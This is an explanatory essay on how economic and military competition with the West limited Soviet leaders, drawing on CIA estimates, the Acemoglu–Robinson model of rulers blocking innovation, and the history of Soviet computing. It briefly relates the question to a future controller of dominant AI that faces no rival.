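# Competition with the West as a constraint on Soviet rule, and what its absence would mean for a dominant AI controller

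## What does it mean to say that the West constrained Soviet rule?

The Soviet Union was a one-party state that existed from 1922 to 1991. Its leaders answered to almost nobody at home, where no voter, judge or newspaper could limit what they did. But after the Second World War they had to compete with the United States and its allies, which were richer, made better machines in most fields and kept large armed forces ready to fight the Soviet Union. Saying that the West constrained Soviet rule means that this competition narrowed what the leaders could do, at home as well as abroad. The case also bears on whether a person, company or government that controlled the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and had no strong rival left, would be free of any such limit.

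### The party and the plan

The Communist Party held a monopoly on political power. Its top body was the Politburo, a committee with about ten to fifteen voting members for most of the period, and the Politburo's leading figure was the party's general secretary. Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger explain in *Building communism by numbers* that the party claimed the right to set the direction of the country's development, while the ministries, planning agencies and courts carried out whatever policy it chose.

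Soviet citizens voted, but until the late 1980s the ballot normally carried one approved candidate. Judges and editors owed their posts to the party, and censors read newspapers and books before they were published. The leaders did have to fear each other, and in October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office. This was a real check, but only a few hundred senior officials could exercise it.

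The state owned nearly all industry. A planning commission, Gosplan, turned the Politburo's priorities into output targets for goods such as steel, cloth and electricity, and tried to match the supply of each material to the needs of the factories that used it. Ministries then divided the targets among their plants. Officials also set prices. A factory manager's success depended on meeting the target. No competing firm could take the factory's customers, and plants that lost money rarely closed. Because there was no competition inside the country, the capitalist economies were the main working example of what the same labour and materials might have produced if organised differently.

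| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1917 | The Bolsheviks, later renamed the Communist Party, seize power in Russia |
| 1928 | The first five-year plan begins, and with it forced industrialisation under Joseph Stalin |
| 1941–45 | War with Germany |
| 1953 | Stalin dies; Khrushchev wins the struggle to succeed him |
| 1961 | The party adopts a programme that promises abundance by 1980 |
| 1964 | Leonid Brezhnev replaces Khrushchev; US officials publicise a sharp slowdown in Soviet growth |
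| 1970 | On a contested US estimate, Soviet output peaks at 57% of the American level |
| 1981 | The Politburo decides against sending troops to Poland |
| 1983 | President Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme |
| 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes general secretary and soon begins to reform the system |
| 1989 | Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe |
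| 1991 | Hardliners attempt a coup in August and fail; the Soviet Union dissolves in December |

### "Catch up and overtake"

Comparison with rival countries mattered more to the Soviet government than to most, because the party's doctrine held that socialism would replace capitalism by being more productive. Khrushchev told the party congress of October 1961 that the world's highest labour productivity was "the principal thing for the victory of the new social system" (Khrushchov, 1963, *Communism—Peace and Happiness for the Peoples*, the official English edition of his speeches). Because the party rested its right to rule on this claim, people could judge that right by comparing Soviet productivity with the West's.

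The Soviet ambition to overtake the West predated Khrushchev. Stalin had warned in 1931 that a backward country would be beaten, and Fokin and colleagues trace the party leadership's several attempts to write this goal into a formal programme. In a 1938 draft, Dmitry Manuilsky listed thirty-two production targets and proposed passing the United States in steel and electricity by 1955. He also expected workers abroad to see Soviet prosperity and turn against their own rulers, so the party then hoped that comparison would hurt its rivals. Drafts from 1947 set the goal of overtaking the main capitalist countries in manufacturing per head within twenty years. War interrupted the first effort, and the second lapsed after the official in charge died.

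The programme that did pass came in 1961. The congress resolution, which the Georgian party newspaper *Zaria Vostoka* (1961) printed two days later, was unanimous. The party undertook to build communism "in the main" within twenty years, which in economic terms meant the highest output per head and the highest living standard in the world. It was to pass the United States in output per head by 1970. Khrushchev gave the congress these estimates from the planning bodies:

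| | 1960 (actual) | 1970 (target) | 1980 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output, billion roubles | 155 | 408 | 970–1,000 |
| of which producer goods | 105 | 287 | 720–740 |
| of which consumer goods | 50 | 121 | 250–260 |
| Electric power, billion kWh | 292 | 900–1,000 | 2,700–3,000 |
| Steel, million tons | 65 | 145 | 250 |
| Oil, million tons | 148 | 390 | 690–710 |
| Leather footwear, million pairs | 419 | 825 | 900–1,000 |

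The promises to households were just as specific. Real income per head was to double in ten years, and meat consumption was to rise two and a half times. The housing shortage would end within the decade, and by 1980 every family would have its own rent-free flat. Most people would work a 35-hour week by 1970. Khrushchev conceded that Soviet consumption per head was still below the American level, but forecast that by 1980 Soviet incomes would be about 75% higher than those of American working people in 1961.

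Fokin and colleagues see the programme as a serious limit on the leadership. They read it as a contract by which an unelected party bound itself, since it had published a timetable that it could not revise without admitting failure. American analysts who read the speech within a week were less impressed. The CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* (1961) summed up the economics as "more of the same," with heavy industry first and Soviet consumers remaining far behind Western ones even if the party kept every promise.

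The targets support the CIA's view of Soviet priorities, since consumer goods were to fall from about 32% of industrial output in 1960 to about 26% in 1980. Nobody could enforce the contract, either. The party was still in power in 1986, when its revised *Political Program of the CPSU* credited the 1961 text with bringing the country to "developed socialism", a stage short of the communism promised for 1980. But the promised dates and quantities gave people something definite to be disappointed by, and the targets were based on comparison with the United States.

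### The slowdown and the size of the gap

In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, James Noren recalls how preoccupied Washington was in the 1950s with the prospect that Soviet output would overtake American output. At the start of 1964, the CIA announced that Soviet growth had fallen from 6–10% a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5% a year in 1962 and 1963, and President Johnson sent a delegation to brief the European allies. Bad harvests explained much of that dip, and growth partly recovered, but the long-term trend was still downward. *USSR: Trends in Gross National Product* (1987), a secret US government report, put average growth at over 4% a year from 1960 to 1975 and a little above 2% from 1975 to 1986.

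The reason lay in how the economy had grown. More than half of Soviet industrial growth between 1950 and 1963 came from adding labour and capital rather than using them more efficiently. According to the CIA studies that Noren describes, output per unit of labour and capital combined rose by nearly 5% a year from 1954 to 1960, but by only about 2% a year from 1961 to 1963. Planners could not keep adding labour and capital to industry at the old rate, so growth would keep slowing unless efficiency improved. A 1970 CIA paper also found that the returns to new investment were falling steeply. If so, a higher rate of investment would not have stopped the slowdown either.

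Soviet leaders knew about the trend. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, lists newspaper headlines of the time, including a front-page report from January 1970 that Brezhnev had described widespread economic problems and asked for tighter control. Trachtenberg disputes the view of some historians that inflated statistics and ideology hid the truth from the leadership until much later, and Brezhnev's own complaints are hard to reconcile with that view.

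The size of the Soviet economy relative to the American one is less certain. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) uses a CIA estimate in which Soviet gross national product (GNP, the total value of a country's output) peaked at 57% of the US level in 1970. Another CIA estimate, from 1970, put the ratio at 51% in 1969, and one from 1984 put it at 58% in 1975 and 55% in the early 1980s, which would move the peak several years later.

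One difficulty is that the answer depends on whose prices are used. Each country tends to make a lot of whatever is cheap there, so Soviet output looks larger when valued in dollars than in roubles. The CIA's *Rubles Versus Dollars* notes that comparing Italy with the United States produces a similar gap between the two valuations, so artificial Soviet prices cannot be the whole explanation. The agency usually took the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is the square root of their product. For example, invented ratios of 70% in dollars and 45% in roubles would give about 56%.

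Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the result absurd and said that the CIA had overstated the size of the Soviet economy about three times over. By the CIA's own account, the outside economists who reviewed its work for a congressional committee in 1991 also faulted the scale for comparing the two countries, though they judged most of its reports on Soviet growth sound. Trachtenberg concludes that the estimates were probably too high but nowhere near as wrong as Moynihan claimed, since an economy that small could not have built the Soviet armed forces. Even on the CIA's figures, the Soviet Union stopped gaining on the United States around the year in which it had promised to overtake it. Ordinary people were further behind than these totals indicate. The CIA (1966) put Soviet GNP per head in 1964 at 38% of the American level and consumption per head at 31%.

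### External discipline

External discipline is pressure on rulers from rivals abroad rather than from their own subjects or institutions. It requires a peer rival, an outside power strong enough to defeat, outcompete or credibly threaten the ruler. The United States was such a power by any of the estimates above.

The pressure has two parts. Performance pressure pushes rulers to be efficient and to innovate, while pressure to share pushes them to treat their subjects better or give them more. The two can occur together, as they did on paper in 1961, but they do not have to. Fear of a rival's missiles gives a government a reason to train engineers and tolerate some frank talk in laboratories, but not to build larger flats, and the money for missiles may come out of the housing budget. Evidence that rivalry made the Soviet Union build better weapons is therefore not evidence that it made the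 government treat its people better.

Rivalry could put pressure on the Soviet leadership in several ways. As Western technology advanced, especially in computing, Soviet industry and the Soviet military had to match it, copy it or fall behind. The arms race took resources that could have gone to investment or consumption, and Khrushchev told the 1961 congress that the Soviet economy would have grown faster if hostile powers had not forced the country to spend on defence. Soviet citizens, and the officials who travelled, also learned about Western living standards. People who see that others live better under another system may start to judge their own by it, which is called a demonstration effect.

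### Constraint, reform and collapse

Arguments about Western influence on Soviet rule often treat three claims as one: that rivalry with the West constrained Soviet policy, that it caused the reforms of 1985 to 1991, and that it caused the Soviet Union to collapse. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

The most modest of these claims is that rivalry constrained policy. It requires only that the leaders gave up something they would otherwise have done. In 1981, for example, the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening Communist control in Poland, and the Politburo met on 10 December to discuss it. Yuri Andropov, then head of the security police, said that Soviet troops would not go in even if Solidarity took over. *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg 2014) highlights one of his reasons, which was that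 the West would respond with "very burdensome" sanctions and the leaders had to think first of their own country. The historian Mark Kramer considered Andropov's remark an anomaly, and since the Polish government imposed martial law three days later, the Politburo never had to face the consequences of its position. Still, Andropov was a hardliner speaking in a closed meeting, with no public to impress, and his remark shows that Western economic power was a factor in a decision about the Soviet Union's most important ally.

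Nothing in that episode led to reform. Kramer's wider objection, which Trachtenberg reports, is that Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, the three general secretaries before Gorbachev, could all see the Soviet Union losing ground but would never have considered his liberalising steps. If the same pressure produced caution under one leader and open debate under the next, the pressure alone does not explain the choice. Brooks and Wohlforth, who make the strongest case on the other side, find that material pressures on Moscow in the 1980s were much heavier than earlier scholars had assumed, and that many of the new ideas often credited with the change were largely a response to those pressures. But they set out to explain why the Soviet Union pulled back abroad. Contested elections and a freer press at home were a further step, and historians still dispute why Gorbachev took it.

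The claim that competition with the West caused the Soviet collapse needs still more support. Growth had been slowing since the early 1960s and the United States had been ahead throughout, so rivalry alone does not explain why the state collapsed in 1991 rather than in 1975 or 1982. Perhaps competition led to the reforms, which then loosened the party's hold on the press, elections and the republics. In that case the West was one of several causes, and a fairly distant one, because a different general secretary under the same pressure might have kept censorship in place and the Soviet Union intact for years longer, though poor and stagnant.

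## Why would a rival abroad discipline rulers at home?

Many governments have stayed in power for decades while their countries grew poorer, so a foreign rival would not obviously make rulers govern better. Writers have given several reasons why it might. Some explain only the pressure to perform, while others also explain the pressure to share.

### The danger of falling behind

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known answer in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each must protect itself. Waltz argued that states therefore copy what has worked for the most successful ones. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other large European powers copied its general staff, the corps of trained officers who planned its wars. Waltz thought the same pressure pushed revolutionary governments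 to behave more like other states. The Bolsheviks at first scorned ordinary diplomacy, but by the Genoa conference of 1922 they wanted deals with capitalist governments, and Lenin told his delegation to tone down its language.

Waltz compared competition among states to a market, in which firms that cannot match their competitors go bankrupt. But he acknowledged that states fail much less often than firms. If inefficiency seldom destroys a state, states must copy their rivals mostly because their rulers see the danger and act in time, and some rulers will see it late or decide to live with the risk.

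The argument is strongest when two states are far more powerful than all the others. A middling power that falls behind can look for a stronger ally, but no ally available to the Soviet Union was big enough to make up for Soviet decline. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Wohlforth (2000) draws on Waltz to argue that the fate of each superpower in such a world depends mostly on how competitive its own political and economic system is. Wohlforth concedes that such theories explain little about timing and often little about domestic politics. They give us reason to expect that a lagging superpower will try to catch up, but we cannot predict from them whether it will listen to its economists or work its miners harder.

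George Orwell had made a related argument thirty years before Waltz. In his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a forbidden book attributed to the dissident Emmanuel Goldstein explains how the ruling party keeps its power. The book argues that in earlier centuries war kept societies "in touch with physical reality". A government could teach what it liked about religion or politics, but its guns and aircraft had to work, because it could be conquered if they didn't. Its commanders also needed a fairly accurate record of past wars to learn from, which limited how far the government could falsify history.

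In the novel, this limit has disappeared even though the rivals remain. Three superstates fight one another endlessly, but none of them can conquer another, so their rulers no longer suffer for their mistakes and can believe or falsify anything. The war now serves to use up goods that might otherwise raise living standards, and to keep the population frightened.

A novel is not evidence about real governments, but Orwell does distinguish having a rival from being in danger of losing to it. That distinction mattered in practice once the Soviet Union could answer an attack by destroying American cities. Soviet leaders continued to fear a surprise attack, but an American invasion was now very unlikely, so fear of conquest alone can hardly explain how rivalry affected them in the 1970s and 1980s. They could still lose allies, influence and their claim to run the better system.

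### Rulers who had to bargain

Waltz and Orwell explain why a rival might make rulers more competent. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly explained how a rival might also force them to give something up. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he compared governments to protection rackets, since they often charged their subjects for safety from dangers they had created. European kings needed men, food and money from their subjects to fight off rivals. In 1522, after losing Milan, the French king borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants. By 1715 the crown's debt had reached about 3 billion francs, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue.

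Kings could not simply take all of this. Tilly argues that where ordinary people resisted hard enough, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. Resistance achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined in. The English gentry who turned against Charles I changed the country's institutions far more than any of the popular rebellions under the Tudors.

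In this account, rulers share because they need things their subjects can withhold, so the pressure to share should be weak where that need is small. Tilly points to governments that received their weapons from the United States or the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They could survive while putting most of their effort into taxing and policing their own people. In earlier centuries, a state that neglected war was likely to disappear.

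The Soviet Union had no such patron, but it did not have to bargain with merchants either. Its planners could move steel from tractors to tanks without asking anyone for a loan. Soviet workers could still do their jobs badly, and this mattered more as industry came to need skill and care. But they had no assembly where they could trade better work for rights.

Tilly also borrows a calculation from the economic historian Frederic Lane to show who profits from protection. Suppose a prince can keep enemies out and subjects in order for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes. The other 25 million is tribute, the prince's profit from his monopoly of force. If citizens controlled the government, they would want to keep both the cost and the tribute low. A self-interested monarch would raise the tribute as far as possible, and officials who in effect owned the government would do the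 same while also paying themselves well. The Soviet party elite looks most like these officials, and Lane's calculation gives no reason to think a stronger enemy would make them take less.

Tilly acknowledged that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", only a few illustrations from European history. His argument also allows for the opposite result, because governments commonly exaggerate or invent foreign threats and use them to demand more. Using an outside threat to justify repression, secrecy and sacrifice at home is called a siege effect.

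Critics have called Tilly's theory Eurocentric and denied that war automatically strengthens states. In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking*, Hui replies that Tilly was describing causal mechanisms and rejected universal laws, so the theory should not be treated like Waltz's. If Hui is right, the theory allows for threatened rulers who make no concessions, and we need to check whether a given ruler had to bargain. Soviet rulers had much less need to bargain than the kings of France did.

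### Why a ruler might refuse to get richer

A ruler may refuse an innovation that would make the country richer and raise tax revenue, for fear of losing power. This is called blocking. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) model the choice mathematically in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* and call the reason for it the political replacement effect. New technologies and institutions can enrich a ruler's competitors or bring discontented people together, which makes the ruler more likely to lose power. An overthrown ruler cannot collect the gains, and nobody can make a believable promise to compensate the ruler afterwards.

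At the start of each round in the model, the ruler decides whether to adopt an innovation, which costs nothing and multiplies the country's output by α, a number greater than one. Innovations include reforms, such as secure property rights, as well as machines. Chance then determines how costly it would be to replace the ruler in that round. The citizens see this cost and decide whether to keep the ruler, and whoever ends up in power collects the taxes. A ruler who loses power gets nothing from then on.

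The incumbent's advantage, μ, is the average cost of replacing a ruler who has adopted the innovation. The average cost of replacing a ruler who has refused it is γμ, where γ is at least one. If γ is 1, innovation does not weaken the ruler's hold, and if γ is 3, it removes two-thirds of the advantage. But refusing gives citizens a reason to replace the ruler. A challenger would always adopt the innovation, so citizens who keep a ruler who refuses it give up a gain of α − 1.

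Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the cost of replacement is spread evenly around its average. The ruler's chance of staying in power is then ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking, where a result above 1 counts as 1 and a result below 0 counts as 0. The ruler adopts if

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

The left side is the chance of survival multiplied by the larger output the ruler could then tax. The table applies this condition, with invented values, to an innovation that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and destroys two-thirds of the ruler's advantage (γ = 3).

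| Incumbent's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival after adopting | That chance × 1.1 | Chance of survival after blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage over rivals adopts an innovation because citizens would probably remove him if he refused. The most entrenched ruler adopts it because nobody can remove him whatever he does. The ruler in between blocks it because he is safe only if nothing changes. Rulers are therefore most likely to block innovation when they face little political competition but still have reason to fear losing power. Acemoglu and Robinson put the nineteenth-century United States at the competitive end and the landed aristocracies of Britain and, after about 1850, Germany at the secure end. They place Russia and Austria-Hungary in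 the middle.

In an extended version of the model, rulers are more likely to block innovation when power brings them an income that does not grow with technology, such as the dues that Russian landowners drew from serfs. They are less likely to block it when the workforce is well educated, because innovation then adds more to output. The Soviet Union had both features. Officials got better flats, cars and access to special shops through their posts, so they had a lot to lose, but they also governed an educated workforce that could have made good use of new technology.

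### Adding a foreign threat

Acemoglu and Robinson then suppose the ruler learns that a foreign country may invade in the next period. The more the ruler's economy produces, the less likely the invasion is to succeed. Because a successful invasion removes the ruler for good, blocking now carries an added risk.

A simpler calculation shows how this can change the decision. It is an illustration and not the paper's own set of equations. Let p1 be the ruler's chance of losing power at home after adopting an innovation, and p0 the chance after refusing it. Let g be the gain in revenue from adopting, and q the chance of defeat abroad if the country lags behind. For simplicity, adopting removes the danger of defeat completely. The ruler adopts if

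(1 − p1)(1 + g) > (1 − p0)(1 − q).

In every row below the innovation would raise revenue by 10%, so g is 0.10.

| Situation | p0 | p1 | q | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.95 | Blocks |
| Dangerous rival | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.855 | Adopts |
| Dangerous rival, more subversive innovation | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.855 | Blocks |
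| No rival, ruler wholly secure at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

Without a rival, the ruler blocks the innovation, because 10% more revenue does not make up for a one-in-five chance of losing everything. If refusing also brings a one-in-ten chance of defeat, he does better by adopting it. He switches to adopting once the chance of defeat, q, reaches about 7%. In the third row, the rival is just as dangerous, but the innovation would give the ruler an even chance of being overthrown, so he blocks it and risks defeat. He would adopt it only if the chance of defeat exceeded 42%.

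In the last row, a ruler with nothing to fear at home adopts the innovation even without a rival, because he can keep the proceeds. This counts against the idea that rulers need rivals to keep them efficient, and an AI controller whose subjects could not revolt might reason the same way. But the calculation assumes that the ruler wants more revenue and knows what the innovation is worth. The first assumption may fail because a ruler who already has enough might prefer a quiet life. Goldstein's argument in Orwell's novel casts doubt on the second, since a ruler who can no longer be beaten has less reason to find out the truth.

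A foreign threat has less influence in the published model than in the simple calculation, because adopting reduces the danger of invasion in that model without removing it. Once the rival is strong enough to endanger even a ruler who adopts, adopting multiplies his chance of escaping invasion by α, however much stronger the rival becomes. With α at 1.1, a threat can therefore raise the value of adopting relative to blocking by at most 10%. For the ruler in the earlier table with an advantage of 0.20, that raises the value of adopting from 0.77 to about 0.85, still below the 1.00 he gets from blocking. Without the threat, a ruler with an advantage of 0.10 would narrowly prefer blocking, 0.70 to 0.66, so the threat is enough to make him adopt. In this model, then, a rival changes the decisions of rulers who were already close to adopting, but not of those with more to lose.

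A rival can even lead a ruler to block an innovation he would otherwise have adopted. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that military defeat weakened the Russian monarchy at home, and the success of a foreign system might weaken a ruler in the same way. The secure ruler in the last row adopts when he has no rival. Suppose that news of life abroad makes his subjects restless, raising p0 to 0.05 and p1 to 0.20, while the chance of defeat is only 2%. Adopting is now worth 0.88 to him and blocking is worth 0.93, so he blocks.

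### Russia, Japan and China

Russia is the clearest historical case for the model. By Acemoglu and Robinson's account, it built only one railway line under Nicholas I (1825–55) because the state feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would help them move around. After Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, concluded that backwardness was dangerous. He built many railways, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. The earlier fears proved justified, since industrial growth was followed by unrest in the cities and the revolution of 1905.

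Japan's rulers began a defensive modernisation after Britain defeated China in the Opium War in 1842 and an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) mention in a note to the working paper that China, which had suffered the defeat itself, also attempted one. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated manufacturing output per head on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. By his estimates, Japan rose from 7 to 20 and Russia from 8 to 20 between 1860 and 1913, while China fell from 4 to 3. An outside threat may give rulers a motive to modernise, but it does not ensure that they succeed.

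Austria-Hungary fits less well. Acemoglu and Robinson mention its turn towards industry when they introduce the effect of external threats, but they date that turn to the revolution of 1848, a domestic upheaval. Austria-Hungary's output per head on Bairoch's scale then nearly tripled, from 11 in 1860 to 32 in 1913, a slightly faster rise than Russia's. A government's fear of its own subjects can evidently push it towards industry as well as away from it. Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings of these cases speculative and say firmer conclusions would need statistical tests.

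### Who gets the gain?

The model has a larger gap on whether rivalry helps a ruler's subjects, because it allows rivalry to change how much the country produces but not how the ruler and the citizens divide it. Citizens can always switch to informal work that the state cannot tax, which puts a fixed ceiling on the tax rate, and the ruler always taxes up to that ceiling. When an innovation raises output by 10%, the ruler's revenue and the citizens' income therefore both rise by 10%, whether or not there is a foreign threat. The result that external threats discourage blocking is thus about performance pressure, and the model does not cover the pressure to share.

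A real government under threat can change the division, for example by spending the whole gain on arms. It can also modernise in ways that strengthen its own power. Japan's new leaders took away the powers of the regional lords and left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government. They adopted a constitution on the Prussian model that reserved the upper house largely for the ruling elite and gave the military sweeping powers. But Russia freed its serfs after the Crimean War, so the same kind of pressure can also lead to a large concession. The bargaining Tilly describes might help explain the difference, but the model leaves it out.

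The model also assumes that rulers either adopt an innovation fully or block it, whereas governments can often adopt a technology for the army and withhold it from everyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson quote a historian who describes the early nineteenth-century Prussian state as wanting industry with military uses but being suspicious of railways. They note in their working paper that rulers will always adopt innovations that raise output without making their own overthrow more likely. A closed tank factory comes close to meeting that condition, since it strengthens the state abroad and gives nobody outside the factory a new means of organising. Computers were harder to restrict in this way, and Soviet officials hesitated to let ordinary citizens use them.

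## How far behind was Soviet computing, and why did it matter?

Soviet engineers began building electronic computers in the late 1940s, soon after the first American and British machines. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes a campaign in the party press, begun in 1950, against cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The critic who started it attacked a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener without opening it, having read about the subject in *Time* magazine. Soviet libraries then withdrew the book.

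The armed forces wanted computers anyway, because they feared being left behind. In January 1950 the government set two teams to work in secret on a large, fast machine for military calculations, one in the Academy of Sciences and the other in an industrial ministry. The ministry's machine, the Strela, won in 1954, and its seven copies helped design the hydrogen bomb. An improved version of the Academy's BESM became the fastest computer in Europe. The engineers avoided suspect words, calling a computer's "memory" its "storage". In 1955 three leading figures in military computing defended cybernetics in a philosophy journal that had condemned it, arguing in effect that it worked and so must be ideologically sound. The 1961 party programme named cybernetics as crucial to building communism.

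Rivalry with the United States evidently helped overcome party doctrine here, though Stalin's death in 1953 mattered too. Genetics, which had much less to offer the armed forces, also began to recover in those years.

By the end of the 1960s, the best Soviet computer was respectable. The CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities* rated the BESM-6 close in arithmetic speed to the CDC 6400, an American scientific computer from 1966, but closer overall to the CDC 3600 from 1963. Ordinary Soviet machines were much worse. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), the Minsk-32, perhaps the most widely used Soviet computer for data processing, ran for about 20 hours on average before failing, while American data-processing machines ran for several hundred. Most Soviet computers were much better at handling numbers than text, so they suited physicists better than planners or warehouse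 clerks. Users also altered their machines, so a program that ran on one computer might not run on another of the same model.

### Copying IBM

The System/360, which IBM began delivering in 1965, was a family of computers of different sizes that could share programs. In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet planners decided to build their own version, called Ryad ("series") or ES, for Unified System. They hoped that using a proven design would reduce development costs and lead to mass production sooner, and that the machines could run programs already written for IBM's. Some people involved thought it degrading to copy IBM. Five East European allies joined reluctantly, because they had their own computer plans.

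The Soviet designers copied the System/360's architecture, which includes the instructions a computer runs and the format of its data. But they had to build the machines from their own chips, which ran at different speeds from IBM's. This made IBM's microprograms, the layer of software closest to the circuits, practically useless, so they had to write new ones. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Young programmers disliked the tedious work. The commands stayed in English, so some operators worked with dictionaries beside them.

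East Germany copied more literally. Its engineers took IBM equipment apart and measured the pieces. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that this required at least 7,000 person-years. The resulting ES-1040 was the most reliable of the early Ryads and could run an unmodified IBM operating system.

Copying from publications was also risky. Western articles had praised many-layered circuit boards, and the designers of the large ES-1050 used boards with twelve layers. American firms had found such boards hard to manufacture and typically used no more than four layers for the same job. The CIA suspected that the Soviet designers had missed this change.

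Copying therefore saved less work than the planners had hoped, though it spared them the risk of backing a bad design. It also caused delay, because Soviet engineers had to wait for the original to exist, then obtain it, understand it, redesign it for local parts and prepare the factories. Serial production of Ryad began in late 1972, when IBM was already delivering the System/370. The next family, Ryad-2, copied the 370 and reached customers in the late 1970s. Both families arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. Soviet designers could not easily abandon IBM's architecture, because Ryad owners now had software and training that depended on it.

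A Soviet design might not have done better than a copy of IBM's. It would have needed the same chips, disk drives and factories. In 1973 the CIA blamed these and poor coordination for the programme's troubles, but called the idea of copying IBM sound. A deputy head of Gosplan had spoken of 12,000 to 15,000 new machines for the five years to 1975, but the whole bloc made about 1,700.

### Measuring the lag

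The most detailed American measurement of the gap is the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, a secret assessment from March 1985, the month Gorbachev took office. It compares when customers in each country first received civilian products that did the same job, and treats these products as a fair guide to general-purpose military computers as well.

| Technology | US lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory (working memory on chips) | 3–5 |
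| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |

The supercomputer figure comes from the first American delivery in 1976 and the CIA's judgement that no Soviet equivalent would appear before 1985. Disks held back the other equipment, because a fast processor is little use if it has to wait for data. The analysts expected the American lead to grow by one to three years in all the main technologies by 1986.

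Comparing when countries first delivered a technology makes a country that can build a few good machines, but not many, look more advanced than it is. The CIA acknowledged this and thought that accounting for quality and quantity would add several years to the American lead, about four for mainframes. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) collects estimates from the mid-1980s that put the overall gap at ten to fifteen years.

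The difference in volume was much larger, and it grew.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital computers made in 1972 | 1,300 | More than 20,000 | 1 to 15 |
| Digital computers in use in the early 1970s | 8,500 | More than 100,000 | 1 to 12 |
| Personal computers made in 1987 | 51,000 | 8,668,000 | 1 to 170 |

Low volume also made quality harder to improve. Major American chip makers attributed much of their progress to huge production runs, which let them quickly find the steps that ruined the most chips. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller. Soviet engineers therefore had fewer failures to learn from, and prices stayed high. In 1984 Leo Bores, an eye surgeon who ran a medical software company, came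 back from Moscow with a quoted price of $17,000 for the Agat, a Soviet computer modelled on the Apple. That was about ten times the price of an Apple, though a 1986 estimate valued the Agat at $5,000.

Machine counts don't measure total computing power, because one mainframe can do the work of many home computers. Published totals should also be treated with caution. Wellman repeats a Soviet estimate, printed in an American magazine in 1988, that by 1990 American computers would make about 50 billion more calculations a day than Soviet ones. But a single Ryad mainframe running at a million operations a second would perform 86 billion operations in a day, so either the estimate is wrong or a "calculation" meant something much bigger than one operation.

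### Why purchases and stolen designs did not close the gap

In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory from a Japanese company and installed it in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia. The factory made plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on wires. This memory cost about a dollar a bit, but it kept its data without power and withstood radiation, so it suited missiles and spacecraft. The Japanese company handed over the plant in December 1976, the same year it stopped making such memory itself. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5% of its capacity. According to the CIA, the Japanese equipment worked, but the Soviet metals fed into it were of poor quality.

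Soviet planners allocated materials in advance, so a factory could not look for another supplier of metal, as one in a market economy would have. The CIA thought this system too rigid for computers, whose designs often change during production. Critical components regularly ran short, especially for new products. The CIA (1987) reported that thirty ministries were by then involved in developing and producing personal computers, and that enterprises often could not try new ideas because their requests were not in an authorised plan. Ministries could also obstruct one another. The electronics ministry was already the main supplier of chips to the ministry that made most minicomputers when it decided to make its own.

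Production targets made matters worse by rewarding quantity. Factories could meet their quotas with unreliable machines, and customers got late repairs and little help with installation. A manager who stopped the line to introduce something better risked missing the target and gained little if it worked. Price also gave customers reason to hesitate. The CIA estimated in 1973 that the Ryad model about as powerful as the old Minsk-32 would cost nearly twice as much. Some managers may not have wanted computers. Wellman illustrates this with an invented plastics manager who keeps a hidden stock of raw materials and dreads a system that would trace them.

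Secrecy wasted much of the country's talent. Institutes hid any work with a possible military use from one another, so teams unknowingly repeated what others had done. Too few experienced programmers had clearance for classified work, which probably delayed many military projects. The state justified this secrecy by the foreign threat, so rivalry with the West was partly responsible for holding back Soviet engineers, though it also gave their leaders a reason to build better computers.

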